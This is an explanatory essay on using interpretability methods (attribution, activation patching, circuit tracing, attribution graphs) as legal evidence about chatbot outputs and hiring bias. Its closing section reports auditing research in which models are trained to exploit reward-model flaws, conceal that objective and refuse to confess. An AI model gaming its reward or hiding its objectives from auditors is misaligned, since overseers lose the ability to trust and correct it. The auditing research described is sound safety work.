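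| Test | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one factor | Output drops from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 1 |
| Start with neither and add one | Output stays at 0 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Gradient | 1 for each factor | 0 for each factor |
| Integrated gradients | ½ for each factor | ½ for each factor |
| Shapley values | ½ for each factor | ½ for each factor |

Deleting a factor from the input applies the "but for" test. When the model needs both factors, each is a but-for cause of the answer. When either factor alone is enough, neither is a but-for cause, although the answer would not have appeared if both were deleted. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains that the term is usually defined as a case where two or more distinct sets of causes were each sufficient for the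 outcome and no member of those sets is a but-for cause. US courts generally make an exception to the but-for test in these cases. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house, when either alone would have destroyed it. Someone who negligently started one of the fires can't escape liability by arguing that the other would have burned down the house anyway.

A court therefore needs to know which version of the case it has, and it can't learn that from "one half each". The expert can find out by running the model on all four combinations of the two factors. Suppose the probability of "safe" is 2% with neither factor, 60% with the doctor's approval alone, 65% with the instruction alone and 70% with both. The Shapley values are then 31.5 percentage points for the approval and 36.5 for the instruction. The four probabilities are more useful, because they show that "safe"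 would still have had a probability of at least 60% if either factor alone had been removed.

### Changing activations

Editing the text shows which part of the input mattered, but not which part of the model responded to it. For that, an expert can use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with a model that should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The researcher proceeds as follows:

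1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the score of "are" minus the score of "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace that component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute from it.
4. Record the score difference again. The change from step 2 is the component's effect.

In the chatbot case, the expert could save the activation from a run of the same conversation without the operator's instruction. If patching it into the original run sharply lowers the probability of "safe", that is evidence that the instruction acted through that component.

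In ablation, the researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with its average over ordinary text, or with its value on unrelated text. Mueller notes that zero is usually a poor choice unless the component's normal resting value is zero. The average can also be a value that the component never produces on real text. The output may then change because the replacement value was abnormal, and opposing counsel can fairly ask whether that happened.

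An expert can also remove a single concept and leave the rest of the activation alone. If u is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and v is the activation, then v·u measures how far v extends along that direction, and the edit subtracts this part:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

With only two numbers per activation, removing the direction (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

If one factor affects a second, and the second affects a third, the first does not necessarily affect the third. In an example that Mueller borrows from philosophy, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives because of it. The boulder made him duck, but it did not save his life. Similarly, an instruction may change a component of the model that affects the answer, even though the answer would have been the same without the instruction. An expert who attributes the answer to the instruction therefore has to test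 the instruction's effect on the answer itself. The same problem arises with circuits, which are maps of a model's computation that researchers build by combining many interventions.

### When the model compensates for an ablation

As with the two fires, a real network can have a second cause that compensates when the first is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one attention layer was disabled in language models recalling facts, another layer increased its own effect and partly made up for the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, found similar behavior in "backup heads". Heads are the parallel units within an attention layer.

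Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of text on which the models were trained. They found self-repair there too, but it did not fully restore the head's original effect. It also varied widely from prompt to prompt, and sometimes the later components overcorrected. This variation is a problem for an expert witness because a lawsuit may concern only one prompt. A small change after an ablation could mean that the head did little, or that it did a lot and other components compensated. Where the model overcorrects, the head could even appear to have worked against the output it supported.

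Mueller classifies self-repair as preemption, in which one cause acts and a backup would have acted in its absence, and which is closely related to overdetermination. He recommends disabling the component where it was active and activating it where it was not, which corresponds to the first two rows of the table above. He also suggests disabling the components already found and checking whether others then start to affect the output. Testing every combination is impractical, since 1,000 heads form almost 500,000 pairs.

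The problem may be less common than the analogy suggests. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components acted at once and each alone was enough to produce the effect. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one makes at least some difference.

### Race and sex in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used interventions to study hiring discrimination, an issue courts already hear. They gave language models real résumés of IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They submitted each résumé several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

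With short prompts, the four open models had average racial gaps in interview rates of 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, the job locations and the company's description of its culture. Mistral Small's gap grew from about 2 points to between 11 and 12, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones, and where sex made a difference, the models favoured women. Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points with one anti-discrimination instruction and 14.9 with another, so an expert in a real case would need the employer's exact prompt.

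The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, citing Baker's outdated résumé format and lack of experience at modern technology companies.

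They then removed race and sex from the activations of the open models. To find the directions, they used a separate set of invented decisions about people from different groups. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and divided each number in the result by its usual spread. After scaling the result to length one, they had a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. During each hiring decision, they moved every activation to that midpoint, at every layer and token, once for race and once for sex:

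v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They chose the midpoint because simply deleting the directions had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the average gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni group from one of two historically Black or two predominantly White universities, so the directions had captured more than names. But averaging over the four instructions hides some of the remaining bias. Mistral's racial gaps after the edit were 3.2 and 1.8 points in favour of White candidates and 1.8 and 0.9 points in favour of Black candidates, an average of 0.6. On Gemma-3 12B, one gap between men and women was still 5.4 points.

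This is much better evidence about these models in general than a probe that only detects race in their activations. Changing the racial information changed the racial gap, so the models were using that information.

### What this could prove about one rejected applicant

Suppose Mistral had rejected a White man under the Meta prompt with the first anti-discrimination instruction. In that test, it accepted 29.7% of the White versions and 44.1% of the Black ones. Out of 100 White versions, it rejected about 70, and at least 14 of those (about one in five) would have earned an interview with a name that suggested a Black candidate. The true share could be higher, because some decisions may have changed in the other direction and offset part of the difference. These statistics support a claim about the system, but they don't show that this man was more likely than not among those affected.

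The expert can learn more by rerunning the man's own résumé with different names. If several names that suggest another race each change the answer from no to yes, the man's apparent race made the difference to the model's decision on that résumé. The expert needs several names because a single name can also suggest age or social class. This test requires the same model and the full prompt, but not activations.

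Removing the race direction instead tests how the model would have decided if it had not distinguished candidates by race. On Mistral, averaged over the four instructions, the edit lowered the acceptance rate for Black candidates from 45.5% to 32.7% but hardly changed the rate for White candidates, which went from 33.9% to 33.2%. The man might therefore have got an interview if he had appeared to be Black, but still have been rejected by a model that ignored race. Lawyers would have to argue about which comparison the claim requires. If interview places were limited, he could also argue that favoured candidates took his place, but the experiment can't show this because the models judged each résumé separately.

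Even if the edit turned his rejection into an acceptance, race might not have caused the rejection. On Gemma-3 12B, the edit raised the overall acceptance rate under the Meta prompt from 53.5% to 67.0%. In one test with a General Motors prompt, acceptance of White candidates rose from 50.9% to 80.2%, but acceptance of Black candidates, whom the model had favoured, also rose from 60.4% to 80.2%. The edit had made the model more lenient towards both groups. An expert should therefore repeat the edit in random directions, with changes of the same size. If those edits also turn the rejection into an acceptance, the original result is only weak evidence that race caused the rejection.

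A plaintiff may not have to prove but-for causation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, also lets a plaintiff succeed by proving that race or sex was a motivating factor. An employer who proves that it would have made the same decision anyway then avoids paying damages. Evidence that the race direction affected the model's score could help the plaintiff prove that race was a motivating factor, if a judge admits it. The model's decision without race could help the employer prove that it would have made the same decision.

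### Objections to attribution

Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image-recognition model's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the best-known early warning about attribution, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that explains what the model learned should then change, but maps from two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the model. Plain gradients passed the test. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible, and a juror could easily mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

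*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the results of these tests depend on the images. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the correct label, Guided BackProp passed as well. This result weakens the case against Guided BackProp, but the tests can still help exclude other methods. Passing shows only that a map responds to the model, since nobody knows what the correct map would be.

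Different attribution methods also give conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods. One interviewee described a refused loan for which one method counted a past bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it as a reason against refusal. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to resolve the conflict in 86% of responses.

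Sarpong and Commey respond that the methods make different assumptions, so asking which one is correct usually makes little sense. A court, however, has a particular question to answer and can reject a method that answers a different one. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This does not help with a model that has already caused harm, and two methods can agree and both be wrong.

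Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general version of the problem in the two-factor table. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. (A method is linear if, whenever the inputs don't interact, it gives each input the attribution it would get on its own.) For any two ways in which a flexible model might respond to small changes in an input, they show that there are two models that respond in those ways and receive the same attribution. No test based on the attribution alone can then do better than guessing in the worst case:

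specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose an expert uses SHAP to decide whether a model is sensitive to an applicant's postcode. Sensitivity here is the share of sensitive models that the expert is guaranteed to identify, and specificity is the share of insensitive models that the expert is guaranteed to clear. An expert who answered "sensitive" at random 70% of the time would achieve 70% sensitivity and 30% specificity, and by the theorem, SHAP guarantees nothing better than such guessing.

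A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times with the relevant input changed, as in the hiring case's name swap.

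The preprint *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated inputs, such as income and postcode, by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, meaning that equally good models can rank the same inputs differently. This limit matters more when an expert trains a substitute model because the original is unavailable than when the dispute concerns one fixed set of weights.

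### When each side picks its method

Litigation makes these weaknesses worse. A developer debugging a model wants the right explanation, but each party to a lawsuit wants one that helps it win. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that a party can often get a convenient explanation without cheating. It can choose the explanation method, its settings and the reference data. A company that builds the model can also choose among equally accurate versions. In one of their examples, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for those predictions.

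The choice of reference data alone can reverse a conclusion about which factor mattered most. For example, a lender's model might score applicants by adding their income in thousands of dollars to ten times their years in work. An applicant with an income of 40 and three years in work scores 70. In such a model, the Shapley value of each input is its weight times the applicant's difference from the reference average. Compared with all applicants, who average 60 and four years, she loses 20 points for income and 10 for experience. Compared with applicants from her own town, who average 42 and six years, she loses 2 points for income and 30 for experience. Her expert can use the first comparison to identify income as the main factor, and the lender's expert can use the second to identify experience, without either making an arithmetic error.

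A company can also deliberately manipulate the results of LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real applicant, so the company can change the model's behaviour on those inputs without changing its decisions about real people. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) presents such attacks on both methods.

Sarpong and Commey later proposed a checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, including what counts as absent and what the baseline was. A judge could require both sides to disclose these assumptions, and preferably to settle them before anyone runs the analysis. Disclosure would make it harder for an expert to try ten baselines and report only one, though it wouldn't show which assumptions are right.

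An expert who intervenes on a model's activations can also select a favorable result, because the expert chooses the contrasting text, the layer, the component and the size of the change. Testing every layer of a 36-layer model and reporting only the one with the largest effect is similar to trying ten baselines and reporting only the most favorable one. But if the other side has the same weights and recorded text, its expert can repeat the intervention, test the unreported layers and add the missing controls.

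Bordt and colleagues say an examiner who can query a model should ignore its owner's explanations and test its decisions directly. They were writing about European transparency law and decisions based on tables of personal data, but their advice also applies to a chatbot. To find out whether the doctor's approval or the operator's instruction led to the word "safe", the examiner should start with the four runs on edited text. Activations become useful when the text can't be edited cleanly, as when a résumé reveals race through dozens of small details that nobody could remove without rewriting it.

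## Can circuit analysis reconstruct the steps behind an output?

Running the edited versions of the medicines conversation can show that the operator's instruction made the word "safe" more likely, but not how the model got from the instruction to the word. The family may argue that the model identified the drug interaction and gave a reassuring answer anyway. The operator may reply that the model never identified it. Both claims are about the steps the model took. Researchers try to describe such steps by finding a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour.

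### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. The average difference between the two scores is 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

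To find which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads were responsible for the output, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from it using path patching. This kind of activation patching changes what a head passes to selected later components but leaves its other effects unchanged. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

1. They looked for heads that directly affect the final scores. Three heads in late layers attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
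2. They looked for heads that control where those three attend. Four heads in middle layers steer them away from "John".
3. They looked for the source of the information that those four use. Earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice.

The circuit first detects the repeated name, then turns attention away from it and copies the other name. The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that work against the right answer and eight backups that take over when the copying heads are disabled.

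Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing the activations of every head outside it with averages from the three-name sentences. The score difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance, a measure called faithfulness.

The researchers also tested completeness, meaning whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. They disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model and compared the results, which should stay close if the circuit is complete. The results were close for randomly chosen heads and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for the selection of heads that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit thus reproduced most of the behaviour under normal conditions but lacked parts that the model could use.

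A smaller circuit that left out the backups and the two opposing heads was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1, but it was easier to prove incomplete. An expert who reports only a high faithfulness figure has not shown that the circuit is the whole mechanism.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict that repeating "Mary" should confuse the model if it relies on detecting a repeated name. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. A court should give this result more weight than the faithfulness figure, because the prediction could have failed. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit and that they do not fully understand why the model fails on them. They also left the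 feed-forward networks out of the circuit, although the model could not do the task when they disabled every one after the first layer.

### Splitting activations into features

Knowing which attention head matters does not reveal what information it carried. A single head or neuron may also do many unrelated jobs. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

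A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a short list of active features. It works in two steps:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x), and x̂ = W_dec a

Here x is the activation, and a lists the strength of every feature. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, so most features are inactive. W_dec contains one direction per feature, and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from the active ones. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

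‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(a)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(a) is a penalty that grows as more features become active or their strengths increase, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild the activation (2, 2) from the first two features, each at strength 2, or from the third alone, at strength 2.8. The penalty is lower for the third alone. If the features were labelled "medicine", "danger" and "overdose", an expert would report "overdose" because the autoencoder is trained to use few features. Training it this way often produces features that people can interpret, but it relies on an assumption about how the model stores information.

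*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input, so its features describe a step in the computation. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature is computed from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs at that layer and every later one. The transcoder trained for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

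### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a map of how features influenced one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. It explains one output token. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They replace the model's feed-forward networks with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.
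2. They adapt the replacement model to the prompt. At each layer and token, they measure the gap between the original's output and the transcoder's prediction and add it back as an error node. They also copy from the original its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones.
3. They calculate the influence of each active feature on later ones by multiplying its strength by a connection weight. A feature with strength 5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 2 to the next feature.
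4. They prune the graph, removing nodes and connections that hardly affect the output. The default setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. They group related features by hand and label the groups.
6. They suppress or strengthen these groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the replacement model's output matches the original's exactly. The error nodes guarantee this by making up for whatever the transcoder misses, so the match would be just as exact if the transcoder had learned nothing. A jury might find the match impressive, but evidence that the graph describes the original model has to come from the interventions in the last step.

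### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised the connection between the two cities.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

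The researchers then intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

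The last test separates the two explanations well, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce "Sacramento". It shows that the model can use the intermediate step to choose a capital, but not how much of the original answer came from that step rather than the shortcut.

Another of their prompts is closer to the medicines case. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Asked to choose one more symptom to ask about, the model chose visual disturbances. The graph included features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that this symptom fits the model's alternative diagnosis of a biliary disorder. The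 family in the medicines case would want a similar result, in which features for the drug interaction were active and suppressing them made the word "safe" even more likely.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The quarter is the share of prompts for which the researchers found a graph satisfying, which is not an accuracy rate because a satisfying graph can still be wrong.

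The graphs don't explain attention, which is a major gap. They show what information moved between positions in the text, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and offered three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the letter B but didn't show how the model picked 1945. The researchers found many cases where this gap made the graphs "essentially useless". The gap could make a graph just as useless in the medicines case if the answer depended on whether the model attended to the instruction or to the drug names.

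Error nodes can also hide the explanation for an output. When the researchers scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret or trace further back.

A graph shows only active features, but an output may depend on a feature having stayed inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for a familiar name or question suppress them. To explain an invented answer, a researcher has to find out why these features were off. Similarly, if a chatbot omits a warning, the researcher has to find out why the features that would have led to one were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues look for missing features by comparing two similar prompts, one of which activates them.

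Pruning makes a graph easier for a jury to follow, but it removes more of the computation. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score is roughly the share of the influence on important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

The interventions have limits too. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, try different layers and use the layer with the largest effect. They also keep the attention patterns fixed. In a broader test, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of disabling the first feature. An intervention had similar effects on the replacement model and the original model one layer later, but the effects diverged over many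 layers. An expert can more safely claim that one feature activated the next than that a long chain of features led from the prompt to the answer.

### How features get their labels

A feature is a list of numbers, and somebody has to decide what it represents, such as "Texas" or "danger". Because transcoders have millions of features, researchers often use another language model to write a short description of each feature based on texts that strongly activate it.

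To score the description, researchers usually give it to a language model along with new texts and ask which ones activate the feature. Suppose 50 of 100 texts activate a feature labelled "overdose". If the scoring model picks 45 of those and 20 of the others, it classifies 75 of the 100 correctly. The score depends on the choice of texts. If the other 50 were about gardening, even the vague label "medicine" would score well. A fair test for a lawsuit would instead use texts that discuss medicines but not overdoses for those 50.

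Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written feature labels but generally found human ones more reliable. The researchers still mislabeled one feature, thinking it represented sums ending in 5 when it detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this by running the model on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Such a complete check isn't possible for a topic like danger, because nobody can list every conversation about it.

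A label can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "during" feature covered only some contexts. A feature labelled "danger" might also respond to danger in only some contexts, so an expert should check whether it does so in conversations like the disputed one.

*ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and labels features. For each group in the Dallas circuit, it compares human descriptions with the best of 20 machine-written ones. An expert who selects labels this way should disclose the number of attempts and score the chosen label on new texts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt that keep its structure but change its content. For instance, a "Texas" feature should stop responding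 when Oakland replaces Dallas.

Some researchers want AI agents to carry out the whole analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 described the Mary-and-John circuit, including its numbered heads, but credited it to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, most of whom were at Redwood Research. The model had evidently learned about the circuit from published accounts, so an agent's success in finding a famous circuit is poor evidence that it could find an unknown one.

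### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this problem of identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

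There are several ways to compute XOR, including these two:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

They give the same result for every input but use different intermediate steps. A full explanation must specify both the steps and the neurons that carry them out. The researchers looked for such explanations in two ways.

The researchers first listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with all other neurons and connections removed. Of these, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. The researchers then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched the activations of each neuron in these circuits. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

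Next, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results of each. They tested each match with activation patching, checking whether the output changed as it should if the network used that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. Activation patching is an intervention, the strongest kind of evidence in this field, but it did not show which algorithm the network used.

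When the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

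These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement a court would face. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm but place it in different neurons, a difference that may not matter to a judge. They acknowledge that language models are very different from their toy networks, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

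### Rival experts

Suppose the family's expert presents a circuit in which the model identifies the drug interaction and the operator's instruction then suppresses the warning. The operator's expert presents another, in which the doctor's approval leads directly to "safe" and the model never identifies the interaction. If both circuits reproduce the model's answer with 90% faithfulness, the judge cannot use that figure to choose between them. Choosing the simpler circuit may not help either, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in the XOR experiments.

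Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it makes correct predictions and helps people control the model. For example, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

This reply works in court when the rival explanations agree on the disputed point. If both circuits imply that the chatbot would have given a warning without the operator's instruction, a court deciding only that question can ignore the circuits' other differences. The court can also check the prediction by deleting the instruction and running the model again.

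The reply fails if the case turns on whether the model identified the interaction, because that is where the two circuits differ. The experts would need a test for which they predict different results. For example, they could suppress the features that supposedly represent the interaction. If the family's expert is right that these features were pushing towards a warning, "safe" should become more likely. The operator's expert would predict little change. Both should write down their predictions before the test. Otherwise, the losing side can keep adjusting its circuit until it fits the result.

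### Circuits that change with the data

A separate concern is whether the same method would find the same circuit twice. Researchers measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the index is 60/140, or about 0.43.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, with an error that researchers should report. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model, repeating the search on 100 new samples from the same data, on paraphrased prompts and with different settings. The circuits were highly unstable under almost all of these changes. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a single connection varied widely between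 sentences of the Mary-and-John type, even when the researchers calculated it exactly. The faster approximations that most studies use added further error.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a partial remedy, a new way of scoring connections. When the researchers resampled the data, this method produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the leading method.

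Wu and colleagues found that models do use different circuits when a prompt is rephrased in a different sentence pattern. They tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to subjects, as in "The book on the table is". The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, and the groups shared almost no connections. The researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible patterns is unlimited.

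They also explain why a circuit can appear to fail badly on individual prompts. They define faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = change in the circuit's preference / change in the full model's preference

Faithfulness is the change in the circuit's preference divided by the change in the full model's, where each change is the difference between the results for the actual sentence and a contrasting one. If the full model's preference changes by 80 percentage points and the circuit's by 77, the faithfulness is 96%. If the full model's changes by 2 points and the circuit's by 5, the gap is still 3 points, but the faithfulness is 250%. An expert should report both changes along with the ratio.

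Some of this instability matters less when a lawsuit concerns a single answer, because a component's effect has a definite value for one prompt and one contrasting text, and both sides can calculate it. But the experts can't assume that a circuit researchers found with short test sentences is one the model used in a long conversation about medicines.

### Reaching larger models

Anthropic's main case studies concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* still used that model's pre-eclampsia graph as an example in September 2026. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, which allow people outside a single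 company to check the method. According to *ADAG*, researchers found a very similar Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. But that model is small by 2026 standards, and the largest model in Wu and colleagues' experiments had only 2.8 billion weights.

An expert would need the weights of a leading 2026 model, and a transcoder trained for that model, to trace one of its answers. If the company had no transcoder, the expert would have to train one, which Ameisen and colleagues say can be costly. The expert would also have to choose which tokens to trace, since each graph explains only one token and the model may have written thousands of tokens of reasoning before its answer. The decisive step could be in any of them, so the other side could object that the expert traced the wrong ones.

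## Can internals prove that a model has a lasting disposition?

A circuit or an attribution graph explains a single answer. The family in the medicines case may want to prove more broadly that the chatbot tends to reassure users who are hoping for a yes. This is a claim about a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. To make it testable, an expert has to specify the behaviour, the conditions, the version of the model and roughly how often the behaviour occurs. The claim that the model "is deceptive" is too vague to check, but another expert could check the claim that the chatbot calls dangerous combinations safe in about 3% of conversations where the user mentions a doctor's approval.

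The model's answer in the case doesn't show how often it gives such answers. The same answer could have come from a model that responds this way to one user in three or to one in a million.

### Why a litigant would want to prove a tendency

In a US design-defect claim, the plaintiff usually has to show that the design created a foreseeable risk. One bad answer is weak evidence about a design because it is partly due to chance, but a measured tendency describes the product that every user received. It also helps to prove foreseeability, since a developer who could have measured the tendency before release can't easily argue that the answer was unforeseeable. An injunction, such as an order to change or withdraw the chatbot, depends on future harm, so the plaintiff has to show that the behaviour is likely to recur.

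Under Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally can't use a person's character to prove that the person acted in line with it on a particular occasion. The rule covers persons, so it probably wouldn't exclude evidence about a model's tendencies, but the concern behind it still applies. Jurors who hear that a model contains a "toxic persona" may stop asking whether the persona affected the answer in the case.

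### An audit with a known answer

To test whether examining a model can reveal its disposition, researchers need a model whose disposition they already know, so they train one to have it. Such a model is called a model organism. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to answers with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal its objective. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents, although the training had never rewarded it for those. This was good evidence of a general objective, because separate habits would not have spread to new cases.

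Four teams that knew nothing about the training then looked for the objective, and three found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, manipulative prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies.

The result shows that access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the internals, because every team with the weights also had the documents used to train the objective into the model. The experiment didn't test the situation of a litigant who gets the weights without the training data.

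### Internal tools against ordinary questioning

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used four training recipes for each behaviour, which gave 56 models, and trained every model not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool. The agent made 16 attempts with each tool on each model. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right.

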